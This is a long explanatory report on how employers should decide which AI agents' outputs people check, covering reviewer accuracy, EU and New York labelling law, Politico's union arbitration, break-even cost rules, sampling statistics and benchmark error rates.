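When the AI's success rate rises from 25% to 50%, the overconfident worker stops checking. The worker then has time for 120 projects, but only 60 succeed, which is fewer than with the weaker model and fewer than the worker would have managed without AI. At 80%, the best choice under these assumptions is not to check at all, so overconfidence no longer does any harm.

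The sceptical worker checks for too long and completes too few projects. This worker's results still improve with every better model, but more slowly. Qi and Wang prove that this holds however much the worker underrates the model, and that results fall over some range whenever a worker overrates it enough.

Qi and Wang did not test this theory on workers. Their formula also treats a failed project as worth nothing, but a published error can do damage. For a publisher, the drop from 69 successes to 60 in the example therefore greatly understates the harm. The overconfident worker also releases 60 faulty projects a week, compared with about 12 for someone working without AI.

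The model can't explain Merali's finding either, because in it checking never spoils correct work, so a person can never bring a project below the AI's own standard. If Merali's participants did damage good answers, the remedy is to limit what they may change, whereas the worker in Qi and Wang's model needs to check more. An employer that gets disappointing results from a better AI model should find out which problem it has before changing the rules.

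### When the reviewer is the one who is wrong

Even an expert reviewer who disagrees with a strong agent may be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished physics problems, using answers supplied by specialists. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of them. The researchers first thought it had failed several of these, but when they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected the errors, the agent's answer proved right in every one of these cases.

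These were false alarms, and they did no lasting harm because the researchers asked before finalizing the scores. An editor who trusted the original solutions and had authority to change the text would have replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found many more mistaken rejections. They had physicists re-examine 250 questions from four physics question sets, for which automated graders had rejected every answer from another OpenAI model. The physicists blamed the model in only 12 cases. In 95, the grader had rejected a correct answer, often because it was written in a different but equivalent form. In the other 143, the question or the official answer was faulty.

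The team looked only at rejected answers, so these figures can't show how often the graders rejected correct work overall. The graders were also software, and a physicist would have recognised many of the equivalent answers. But the physicists found a fault in the question, the official answer or the grading far more often than in the model's physics.

Mistaken rejections make up a larger share of all rejections as agents improve. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 items, reviewers caught 30 of the 50 faulty items and wrongly rejected 38 correct ones. If the agent's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and the reviewers are as accurate as before, they will catch six faulty items and wrongly reject about 40 correct ones. If they rewrite everything they reject, they will alter more than six good items for each faulty one they repair.

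That may still be worthwhile if the six errors are dangerous and the rewriting only makes the good items a little clumsier, but it isn't worthwhile if the rewriting introduces new errors.

### Permission to stop and permission to rewrite

An employer can keep much of the benefit of review, with less risk that edits make the work worse, by separating two permissions. One lets a reviewer hold an item back and ask about it, and the other lets a reviewer rewrite the item and release the new version without anyone else checking it.

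The difference between querying and rewriting matters most when the reviewer is wrong, because a mistaken rewrite can put an error into print, while a mistaken query takes some time to resolve. At the original 5% error rate, reviewers would stop 68 items a week. Spending ten minutes on each query would add about 11 hours to the 167 hours of reviewing. The delay could be a serious problem for a news desk near its deadline, but most internal reports can wait.

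A useful query names the suspected fault and the evidence for it, such as "the budget on page 3 doesn't match the council's figures". The agent or a specialist can check the claim against the source. If the reviewer is right, the agent corrects the passage and the reviewer looks at it again. If nobody can settle it, the item stays unpublished. Chandra and colleagues expect that even the weakest agents they tested would become much more accurate if researchers examined their output and asked for refinements, but they did not measure this.

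Reviewers can fix some errors themselves instead of sending the work back. If a quotation differs from the recording, for example, the reviewer can correct it because the recording shows what was said. Changes to a report's conclusion or reasoning are riskier, since they depend on the reviewer's judgement and may conflict with parts of the report that the reviewer didn't change. A second person should check the new version as if it were a new draft.

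It makes sense to let reviewers rewrite more when they do the task better than the agent. Merali's participants did better with the weaker models than those models did alone, and a local reporter may know things that no agent could find out. The amount of rewriting to allow can therefore differ between tasks in the same office, and it may need to change when the employer adopts a new model.

Limiting rewrites does not help reviewers catch more errors, and in several of the experiments they missed half or more. The limit can also frustrate skilled editors, who may let a weak passage through because sending it back is too much trouble.

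An employer can test whether editing helps by saving a random sample of drafts as they stood before and after review, then having graders compare the two versions without knowing which is which. The graders should count material errors separately from judging general quality, and note which errors the reviewer removed and which they introduced. Comparing AI with people working separately, as Meta has done with its moderators, doesn't show whether editing helps, because it leaves out the editing.

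## What laws and labour contracts require

A law or union contract can require an employer to have people check an agent's work. It can also exempt the employer from another duty, such as labelling a text as AI-generated, if people have checked the work. Where no such rule applies, the employer decides how much of the work people check.

A check is compulsory if publishing unchecked work would break the rule whatever else the employer did. If the employer could still publish lawfully by adding a label, the check is a condition for leaving the label off. The latest text of the rule is the safest guide to which applies, because summaries go out of date. For example, some news reports on a New York bill about AI in journalism described a review requirement that legislators had already removed.

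### The European Union: review it or label it

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest was generated or altered by an AI system. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The law therefore doesn't forbid publishing an agent's article that nobody has read, as long as the article is labelled as AI-generated.

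The duty covers only agents' work that is published, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define as available to a fairly large and open-ended group of readers. It doesn't cover internal reports, private business correspondence or a consultant's advice to a client. It does cover a listed company's report to investors on its website, or a weather service's storm warning on social media. A publisher outside the EU has the same duty if it foresees readers in the EU.

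The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted earlier in the year gave some makers of AI systems until 2 December to meet a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in their output. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that publishers got no extra time. They don't have to label texts that they published before August, but a text that an agent wrote in July and a newspaper published in September needs a label or a proper review. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower).

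The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by someone who knows the subject, with fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief actually exercises the power to approve, alter or reject the text based on its substance. The Commission rules out spell-checking, automated review, the mere existence of an editorial policy, and "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement". In one of its examples, a second AI system reviews and edits AI-written articles before a person checks the grammar, and the articles do not qualify for the exemption.

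The position is less clear for a newsroom that reads only a sample of its agent's stories. The Commission requires control "in practice" over the substance of the text, and it is hard to see how anyone has that over a story nobody read. An editor-in-chief might still claim editorial control over all the stories because they appear under rules that the editor wrote and can enforce. The cautious course is to label the unread stories.

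A review also stops counting if an AI system makes a substantive change afterwards. A newsroom could easily miss this if its agent updates stories as events develop or fixes a passage after the editor has signed off. The editor would need to check the new version, or the newspaper would need to label it.

To prove compliance, media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures and professional standards. Other organisations can sign a voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, which the Commission and the AI Board, where member states sit, have judged adequate. If they sign, supervisors will focus on whether they follow the code. An organisation that doesn't sign must show that it complies in another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information.

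The Commission's explanation of the exemption doesn't set a minimum reading time or prescribe any particular kind of record. An approval recorded without written comment would be poor evidence that anyone had examined the substance. Better evidence would be the reviewer's name, a note of which facts they checked and against what, and a copy of the approved text to compare with the published version. The publisher must also make the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility easy to find.

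The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. A publisher could argue in court for a looser interpretation of "human review", but national authorities will probably start from the Commission's interpretation.

### New York: a review requirement that disappeared

State Senator Patricia Fahy filed the FAIR News Act in July 2025. The original bill, recorded in the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), would have required human review before a news organisation published anything that generative AI had created "in whole or in material part". The reviewer would have been a worker with authority to approve, deny or modify the content. Content made mostly by AI would also have needed a label.

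The original bill would also have barred employers from using generative AI in ways that resulted in dismissals, shorter hours or the transfer of employees' existing duties. A newspaper that replaced some of its editors with an AI checker would probably have broken that rule, however accurate the checker was.

Fahy and Assemblymember Nily Rozic promoted the bill in February 2026. Their announcement, the New York State Senate's *Fahy, Rozic introduce NY FAIR News Act*, described review by an employee "with editorial control", and press coverage repeated that phrase. Hoodline (2026) still reported in June that publishers would need such a review.

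The text that passed contains no such requirement. The Senate bill as amended in late May no longer included the sections on review and job protection, and the final version, S8451-B, has only four sections, covering the legislature's intent, definitions, the labelling duty and enforcement. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) lists the same four. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) is therefore correct that only labelling remained. The opening section still mentions preserving "human news work", but it does not require employers to employ anyone or check anything.

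Under the New York State Senate's final text, news content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI must carry a prominent label at the top, or a spoken notice at the start of audio. The state's attorney general could ask a court to order a news organisation to stop breaking the law, and the court could impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

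The bill exempts content that is eligible for copyright registration. The US Copyright Office does not accept works made solely by AI but allows some leeway for works that show human authorship, according to Briefly's *A new bill in New York would require disclaimers on AI-generated news*. If an editor checks every fact in an agent's story but changes nothing, the story would still need a label because the editor wrote none of it. Rewriting the story might make it eligible and remove the need for a label, even if the editor checked no facts. The exemption could therefore encourage rewriting, which can spoil good work.

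Both chambers passed the bill by 5 June 2026. As of 5 December, there was no public report that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed or vetoed it, and she has until 31 December to decide. If she signs it that day, the law will take effect at the start of March 2027.

On 20 November Hochul vetoed a different AI bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users that AI output may be inaccurate. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that she thought it too broad, because it would have covered artistic work and might have conflicted with free-speech protections. She could object to the FAIR News Act on similar grounds, because it covers entertainment programming as well as news. But she has also signed a law requiring advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers, so the veto is weak evidence of what she will do with the FAIR News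 Act.

### The argument over the bill

Journalists' unions were the main force behind the bill, according to lobbying disclosures cited in Straight Arrow's *New York wants cigarette-style labels on AI-generated fake news*. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that newsrooms can change their AI guidelines at will and that nobody can enforce them. He also argued that language models work with probabilities and don't distinguish fact from fiction. Both arguments support the original bill better than the one that passed, which would enforce labels but not a newsroom's promise to check its facts. The unions' other argument, that readers should be able to tell AI-generated stories from on-the-ground reporting, supports the final bill.

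Publishers object that the label would discredit accurate work. Diane Kennedy, president of the New York News Publishers Association, told Straight Arrow that a newspaper would have to label a correct story "as though it was lacking in credibility". Some evidence supports this concern. In a Gallup survey cited in the same article, more than a third of respondents said they would trust information less if the outlet disclosed that AI had helped write it, and 7% said they would trust it more.

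The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* adds that a station could be liable for a national story it bought from a supplier, even if the station didn't know that AI had written the story. The broadcasters also complain that liability would depend on the tool used, not on whether the story was true. This is true, but a law meant to tell readers how a story was made has to work that way. The broadcasters expect the law to have little practical effect, because nearly everything they broadcast is eligible for copyright.

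Press-freedom advocates are more concerned about state power. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argued that the bill would force news organisations to carry the government's preferred message, and that courts could halt publication with injunctions. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, pointed out that nobody knows how much AI help counts as "substantial". The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) argues that the bill would burden the smallest outlets most.

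The original review clause would have raised its own constitutional questions, because the state would have been regulating how newspapers edit. A union contract largely avoids those questions, because the employer has agreed to the rule.

### Politico: oversight as a term of employment

Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified their first union contract in 2024. According to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that would materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and include human oversight.

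The dispute concerned two products. Live Summaries posted AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate high on Politico's homepage. Report-Builder let paying subscribers generate 500-word policy reports that cited Politico journalists' work. The union filed grievances in August 2024. When the company didn't resolve them, the case went to an arbitrator, a private judge with power under the contract to settle disputes.

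The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to the union, the arbitrator found that the company had given neither the required notice nor a chance to bargain, and that nobody had edited the summaries or reviewed the reports. The summaries contained factual errors that the company did not correct, and the reports had "glaring errors". The arbitrator wrote that AI, as used in these cases, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". That judgement concerned two 2024 products that had no editors, so it is weak evidence of how accurate newer agents are.

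The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. The NewsGuild announced in *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026) that Politico would close Report-Builder and would not bring back Live Summaries. Politico could have offered to have an editor check each tool's output, but checking every report a subscriber requests would have removed much of the speed that made the product attractive, so an oversight clause can determine whether a product is worth running.

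This account comes from the union, which won the case and had reason to present the ruling as broadly as possible. An arbitrator's decision binds only the parties to that contract, although the union calls this one an important precedent for the news industry. Journalists elsewhere would need a similar clause in their own contracts.

### A five-second approval under each rule

Suppose an agent writes a 300-word summary of a town council meeting for a local newspaper's website. An editor approves it unchanged five seconds after opening it. In that time, someone who reads 240 words a minute would have read about 20 words of the summary.

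The table shows how each rule would apply to the newspaper, and how that would change if the newspaper acted differently. It assumes that the FAIR News Act is in force and that the newspaper has the same contract as Politico.

| What the newspaper does | EU AI Act | FAIR News Act as passed | Politico's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves in five seconds, no label | Breach | Breach | Probably a breach |
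| Approves in five seconds, adds a label | Complies | Complies | Probably a breach |
| Checks every fact, changes nothing, no label | Complies, if someone holds editorial responsibility | Breach | Complies, if the union had notice and a chance to bargain |
| Rewrites the text without checking facts, no label | Breach | May comply, if the new text is eligible for copyright | Doubtful |

The Commission's examples include an AI-generated summary of an article about a town council's decision, so in the EU the newspaper could hardly argue that the subject was too minor. It might have a better defence if the editor had read the draft elsewhere and opened the system only to press the button. But the log would show the same five seconds if the editor had read nothing, so the newspaper would need other evidence of the check.

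In New York, the five seconds would make no difference. The newspaper would need the label because an agent wrote the summary and no person contributed any writing. The five seconds could have mattered under the original bill, but it didn't define "reviewed". A newspaper could have claimed that an authorised employee had opened and approved the story, and a court would have had to decide whether that was enough.

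Under Politico's contract, the union would first ask whether the company gave notice of the agent. If the agent materially changed anyone's duties and the company gave no notice, it breached the contract before the editor opened the summary. The 2025 ruling doesn't settle whether the editor's approval counts as oversight, because no editor had handled either product in that arbitration. The union would have a strong argument that five seconds isn't oversight, especially if the summary contained an error that a reader of the whole text would have noticed.

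## Deciding which outputs a person must check

Where no law or contract specifies which of its agents' outputs a person must check, an employer has to decide. It can sort the outputs by type and, for each type, compare what a check costs with the losses it prevents. This makes more sense than reading everything, which is expensive, or reading the same share of every type, which puts as much effort into football scores as into drug doses.

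### Sorting the work by type

The sorting takes four steps:

1. List the types of output. Items belong together if they tend to contain similar errors and those errors do similar harm. "News stories" is too broad a type, because it covers both match results and articles about medicines.
2. Estimate how often the agent gets each type wrong and what an escaped error costs.
3. Ask whether anyone can undo the release, and how much harm happens before they do.
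4. Choose a full check, a random sample or no human check.

The error rate should come from a careful check of a random sample. Estimates of the loss can start with past corrections, refunds and hours spent on repairs. The third step adjusts that figure. An error on a web page might cost $1,000 if it stayed up for a month, but if readers usually report such errors within the hour and the loss is only $100, the employer should use $100. For an email that nobody can recall, the employer should count the whole loss.

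Dayos sorted its IT requests in a similar way, but scored them instead of putting prices on them. Scores are enough for obvious cases, such as password resets, but prices help with types of request where it is unclear whether a check is worthwhile.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a reviewer costs $1,600 a week and reviews for 30 hours of it. An hour of reviewing then costs $53.33, so a 10-minute check costs $8.89.

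The check saves money only if the item is faulty and the reviewer notices. The chance of both is the error rate times the detection rate, and the saving is then the loss that the error would have caused. A check therefore pays when

error rate × detection rate × loss > cost of the check

In the example of 1,000 items a week, 5% are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of those. Checking every item costs $8,889 and catches 30 errors, or about $296 per error caught. The checks are worth it if an escaped error costs more than that. If 1% of items are faulty, reviewers catch six errors for the same $8,889, and the checks are worth it only if an escaped error costs more than about $1,481.

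The detection rate matters just as much. If reviewers catch only 39% of the faulty items, as the programmers did with hidden defects, the break-even losses are $456 and $2,279. A low detection rate weakens the case for the current check, but improving the check may be better than dropping it.

Factories have used a version of this rule for decades. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) describes the tipping point that the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986. A factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. This is the same rule with a detection rate of 100%. If a missed error costs $296, review that catches every error is worth the money once 3% of items are faulty, while review that catches 60% of errors is worth it once 5% are.

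Baudin calls Deming's formula "logically unimpeachable" but points out that the cost of a defect is mostly damage to reputation, which is hard to estimate. The employer can avoid some of this difficulty by working out the break-even loss first. It is easier to judge whether a wrong figure in a client's report would cost more than $1,481 than to estimate the exact cost.

Deming's rule is to inspect either everything or nothing, whichever costs less. If checking one item picked at random saves money, so does checking the next. Papadakis, who worked on inspection technology in manufacturing, analysed several factory cases and found that full inspection had saved money where the rule called for it. Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting, but in several of the cases full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. An employer that expects its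 AI agents to improve should wait for a measured fall in the error rate before it drops a check.

The rule also assumes that an hour not spent reviewing is worth $53.33 to the employer, which is true only if the employer pays for fewer hours or has other useful work for the reviewer.

### Where the rule misleads

Averages can hide rare, very large losses. Suppose nobody checks the 1,000 weekly items, and most escaped errors cost $100 but one in 10,000 costs $10 million. The true average is about $1,100 per error, well above the $296 at which checking pays for itself. But the agents make about 2,600 errors a year, so a $10 million error occurs only about once every four years. In most years the records would show an average loss of $100, and a manager who relied on them would decide not to check. Even the true average understates the problem for a small company, because one $10 million loss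 might bankrupt a company that could survive thousands of $100 losses.

For each type of output, the employer should identify the worst plausible error and have a person check every item that could contain it. The person can check for that error alone. Verifying only the doses in an article about medicines, for example, may take two minutes instead of the 40 needed to check the whole article.

An employer can also leave out losses that fall on other people. Suppose a newspaper's AI agent gives the wrong deadline for a heating grant. Printing a correction costs the newspaper $50, but 20 readers each miss a $200 payment. At a 1% error rate, the expected loss per article is $0.50 for the newspaper alone and $40.50 with the readers included, so a 10-minute check is worthwhile only if the newspaper counts the readers' losses. It should count them, because the readers had no say in whether anyone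 checked the article.

False alarms raise the break-even loss. If reviewers wrongly reject 4% of correct items and each false alarm takes another 10 minutes to resolve, the break-even loss at a 5% error rate rises only from $296 to about $308. If each false alarm also leads to a bad rewrite that does $100 of damage, it rises to $423. At a 1% error rate, the false alarms and bad rewrites together raise it from $1,481 to about $2,141.

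The rule also goes wrong when many items share one error. Suppose an agent is about to send 500 customers a letter based on the same template, and a mistake in the template would cost $20 per letter. Because $20 is far below $296, the rule says that no individual letter is worth checking. But if there is a 5% chance that the template is wrong and a reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing, checking one letter for $8.89 saves $300 on average. Reading the other 499 would add much less, since a reviewer who missed the mistake in the first letter would probably miss it again.

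Baudin mentions a factory practice that suits errors shared by many items. Inspectors check the first and last parts of a production run and infer the quality of the parts in between, which works only if they know the order the parts were made in. Agents' logs usually record the order of their outputs. If an agent is converting prices with an out-of-date exchange rate, the first and last items of the day's batch will probably both show the error. The method doesn't work for errors that come and go, such as misquoting an official.

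### How much a sample can tell

If an all-or-nothing policy is cheapest, the reason to read a sample is to find out which policy to choose. Suppose a careful checker reads 300 randomly chosen items and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because the checker may have been lucky. If the rate were 1%, each item would have a 99% chance of being correct, and the chance of 300 correct items in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely. Statisticians therefore put the 95% upper limit at about 1%. Carter and Woolson's *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (2004) gives the exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect of interest:

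upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

where n is the number of patients or, for an employer, items. A handy approximation is 3 ÷ n. The result is a worst plausible rate, and the actual rate may be much lower.

The limit applies only to the kind of item in the sample. If the checker finds no errors in 300 items spread evenly over six types of output, the upper limit for each type is nearly 6%, because each has only 50 items. If the checker finds three errors in the 300, the estimated error rate is 1% and the upper limit is about 2.6%.

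All of this assumes that the checker finds every error in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm whenever a trial reports none. If the checker would notice only 60% of faulty items, a clean sample of 300 puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.7%. If the checker would notice only 39%, the limit is about 2.5%. Checkers should therefore spend longer on a sample check than on an ordinary review and keep the source documents open. The employer can also test the checkers by planting errors.

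An employer can use the break-even rule to decide how many items to sample. If an escaped error costs $500, an $8.89 check that detects 60% of errors pays only when the error rate is above about 3%. A sample of 100 items with no errors rules that out, so the employer can stop checking every item. It would take about 200 error-free items for a loss of $1,000, and about 2,000 for a loss of $10,000. Sampling can therefore quickly justify dropping a check when errors are cheap, but when they are expensive the employer may need months of full checking to collect the evidence.

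The evidence also goes out of date. According to Papadakis, Deming's rule assumes that someone keeps monitoring the process, so an employer that stops checking everything should keep reading a small random sample. For a type of output with a 1% error rate, it might read 50 items a week and return to full checking if it finds three or more errors. If the error rate stayed at 1%, that would happen in about 1.4% of weeks. If the rate rose to 10%, the first week's sample would have an 89% chance of containing enough errors to restart full checking, but if it rose to 5%, the chance would be only 46%.

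Ready-made sampling plans can let through more defects than their stated limits suggest. Baudin warns that a factory plan with an "acceptable quality limit" of 1% may pass half of the batches in which 10% of the parts are defective. The limit is a defect rate at which the plan will almost always accept a batch, but many buyers mistake it for the highest defect rate that can get through.

### Doubtful items and random ones

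Suppose an agent rates its own confidence and marks 200 of the 1,000 items as doubtful. The doubtful items contain 20 of the 50 errors, and the other 800 items contain the remaining 30. Reading the doubtful items is a good way to catch errors, because 10% of them are faulty, compared with just under 4% of the rest.

Checking only the items that an agent marks as doubtful is a poor way to estimate its overall error rate. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 items and marks 200 as doubtful, and reviewers find errors in 20 of those. A manager who assumed that the 800 confident items were all correct would estimate the overall error rate at 2%, while one who assumed that they had errors as often as the doubtful ones would estimate 10%. If 30 of the confident items have errors, the true rate is 5%. Reviewers could estimate this by also checking a random sample of 100 confident items, which would contain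 about four errors, suggesting about 30 in all 800.

Once the employer has measured both groups, it can apply the break-even rule to each. A 10-minute check is worth its cost for doubtful items if an escaped error costs more than $148, and for confident items if an escaped error costs more than $395. If an escaped error costs $250, reviewers should read all the doubtful items and only a sample of the confident ones. The employer needs to measure the groups again whenever it changes the model, because some models are much better than others at flagging their likely errors.

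### What the published guessing rates mean

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has measured that ability. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's test, which originally had 6,000 short factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models are told to answer only if they are confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. The test's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined.

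In autumn 2026, leading models' guessing rates ranged from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and its Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The firm reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed 59% of the time.

These rates leave out the questions that the model answered correctly, so they don't mean that 4% or 59% of an agent's articles would contain an error. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on six of the other ten, its hallucination rate is 60%. A model that answers 40 correctly and guesses wrong on 12 of the other 60 has a rate of only 20%, but it gives twice as many wrong answers.

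The test conditions also differ from office work. The models had no documents or search tools, while an agent writing up a council meeting has the minutes. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert could answer, and Artificial Analysis has since removed those that had become too easy. An article also contains many facts, and if each of 20 facts had a 1% chance of being wrong, 18% of articles would contain at least one error. An agent's error rate could therefore be higher or lower than its hallucination rate, and Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming their comparisons hold for other uses.

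The range gives a manager good reason to distrust an error rate measured on a different model. Even a better score on the same test may not carry over to the office's own work. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, and its hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than its predecessor's. But in The Decoder's own fact-checking test, according to the site's article *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, it verified only about a quarter of the statements, fewer than its predecessor and far fewer than two rival models. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

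Some tests assess something closer to finished work. In one Artificial Analysis test, a legal document gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, however good the rest is. Another measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept the agent's change. Such results can help an employer choose a model to try, but the employer still needs to check a random sample of its own agents' outputs to estimate their error rate.

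### Four outputs worked through

The table applies the rule to four types of output, using invented figures and the same reviewer cost of $53.33 an hour. The expected saving is the error rate times the detection rate times the loss.

| Output | Error rate | Detection rate | Cost of a check | Loss from an escaped error | Expected saving per check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports result | 1% | 80% | $2.67 (3 minutes) | $3 | $0.02 | No human check |
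| Medical explainer | 4% | 50% | $35.56 (40 minutes) | $20,000 | $400 | Check every one |
| Financial report | 10% | 50% | $53.33 (1 hour) | $5,000 | $250 | Check every one |
| Routine code change | 5% | 40% | $13.33 (15 minutes) | $300 | $6 | Random sample |

The loss for the sports result is small because the website replaces the score automatically when the league publishes the official one. Even if every score were wrong, a check would save only $2.40 on average, so there is no need to keep sampling. This holds only for scores, and a story saying that a player had failed a drug test would need its own row.

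The estimated $20,000 loss for the medical explainer includes harm to readers and is the least certain number in the table. But the check would pay for itself at any loss above $1,778, so the estimate could be more than ten times too high without changing the decision. Since a wrong dose could kill someone, the publisher should check every explainer even if the average loss turned out to be below $1,778. In the EU, the publisher would also have to label any explainer that nobody had properly reviewed.

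A published test gives some idea of the error rate for the financial report. GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It got each of the other 37.5% wrong at least once, so between 7.5% and 37.5% of all its answers were wrong. A firm's own reports may involve easier questions, but each report contains many figures that could be wrong. The check is worth its cost as long as the error rate is above about 2%.

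The decision on the code change is the least secure. A check would pay for itself if an escaped defect cost more than $667, only about twice the assumed $300, or if more than 11% of changes were faulty. If a careful check of 100 random changes found five faulty ones, the upper limit on the fault rate would be just over 10%, barely low enough to support sampling. The $300 figure also assumes that the team can reverse the change before it does much harm. Changes that affect payments or delete customer records don't fit that assumption, so they belong in a separate type that a person always checks.

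## Choosing the checkers and what they see

An employer that requires a person to check an output also has to decide who will do it, what evidence they will get, and whether an AI checker should look first. The same check can take a minute or an hour, depending on who does it.

### People who already know the answer

At Bergens Tidende, a Norwegian regional newspaper, reporters write their own stories and an AI model writes a short version of each one. The reporter checks the short version, then an editor does. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, reports that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, while writing a short version by hand takes three to five minutes. The editor's check adds a minute or two. At the slow end, the two checks together take about as long as writing the short version by hand,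 although an editor would probably look at a handwritten version too.

The paper's development editor estimated these times, and nobody measured them. Trattner also acknowledges not being a neutral observer. Bergens Tidende and its owner, Schibsted Media, help fund the research centre that Trattner directs.

The same editor guesses that one short version in ten needs fixing, usually because of clumsy grammar or a missed main point, and "almost never" because of invented facts. Someone at Schibsted's AI unit told Trattner that invented facts are "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content generally. Both could be right, since summarising a finished story is a narrow task. Bergens Tidende knows of no critical mistake published this way, but it would only know about mistakes that somebody noticed.

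The reporter can check quickly because they already know what the summary should contain. A reporter who watched the council vote 7 to 4 will spot "6 to 5" immediately, while a colleague who wasn't there has to find the minutes first. Trattner contrasts the newsroom with a survey of 1,150 US employees, who said that each piece of AI work that looked finished but wasn't took nearly two hours to deal with. Those were longer documents, so the difference in time can't all be due to who did the checking.

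Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who regularly used agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Several described the same difficulty, finding the agent's code hard to check because they hadn't written it. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change something as small as a font size.

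When an agent fixes one fault, it may change other parts of the code, so developers felt they had to review everything again after a correction. Two rounds of corrections can turn a 10-minute check into a 30-minute one. Software that compares the versions can show which lines changed, but a changed line can break something elsewhere in the code.

To save time, some developers read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others skimmed the code or treated passing tests as proof that it was correct. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, thought the code "looked legit", and released it. The interviews can't show how many errors these shortcuts let through. But the participants were mostly experienced programmers giving agents fairly small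 tasks, and Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to find the work harder.

If someone supplied the facts, the employer should have that person check the work first. But that person may also want the work published, or may not notice what it leaves out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that nobody who benefits from an output's approval should oversee it. Bergens Tidende has the reporter check first and an editor second, which provides some of the benefits of both knowing the facts and being independent.

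Sometimes nobody in the office knows the answer. Mediahuis, a Belgian news publisher, is experimenting with agents that choose stories from sources such as news agencies and parliaments, write them, and check them for factual and legal problems. According to Tobitt, in *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out 'first-line' news reporting*, a person reviews each story at the end. That person hasn't interviewed anyone and may not have read the sources, so the review could take a very different amount of time from those at Bergens Tidende. The best available reviewer is probably a journalist who covers the subject and is given enough evidence to catch up quickly.

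### What to put in the review packet

A review packet is the material a reviewer receives along with the output. Suppose an agent writes a report for a city council on whether to keep a new night bus. The packet could contain the following.

| Part | Example | What the reviewer can ask |
|---|---|---|
| The brief | "Compare the first six months' passengers and costs with the forecast" | Does the report answer the question? |
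| Sources tied to claims | Each passenger figure links to the relevant rows of ticket data | Does the source support the claim? |
| Assumptions | A passenger who changes buses counts as two trips | Would another choice change the conclusion? |
| Tests run | The monthly figures add up to the six-month total | What could still be wrong? |
| Steps that failed | The file for March would not open | Is anything missing? |
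| Points of doubt | Two documents give different fuel costs | Where should I look first? |

The brief matters because a report can be accurate and still answer the wrong question. If the council asked about costs and the agent wrote only about passengers, a reviewer who sees just the report may find nothing wrong with it.

Each source link should open the relevant passage. If it opens a 90-page budget, the reviewer has to search for the cited figure, and a busy reviewer may not bother. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend presenting agents' research as separate claims, each listed with the checks it has passed and what remains unchecked.

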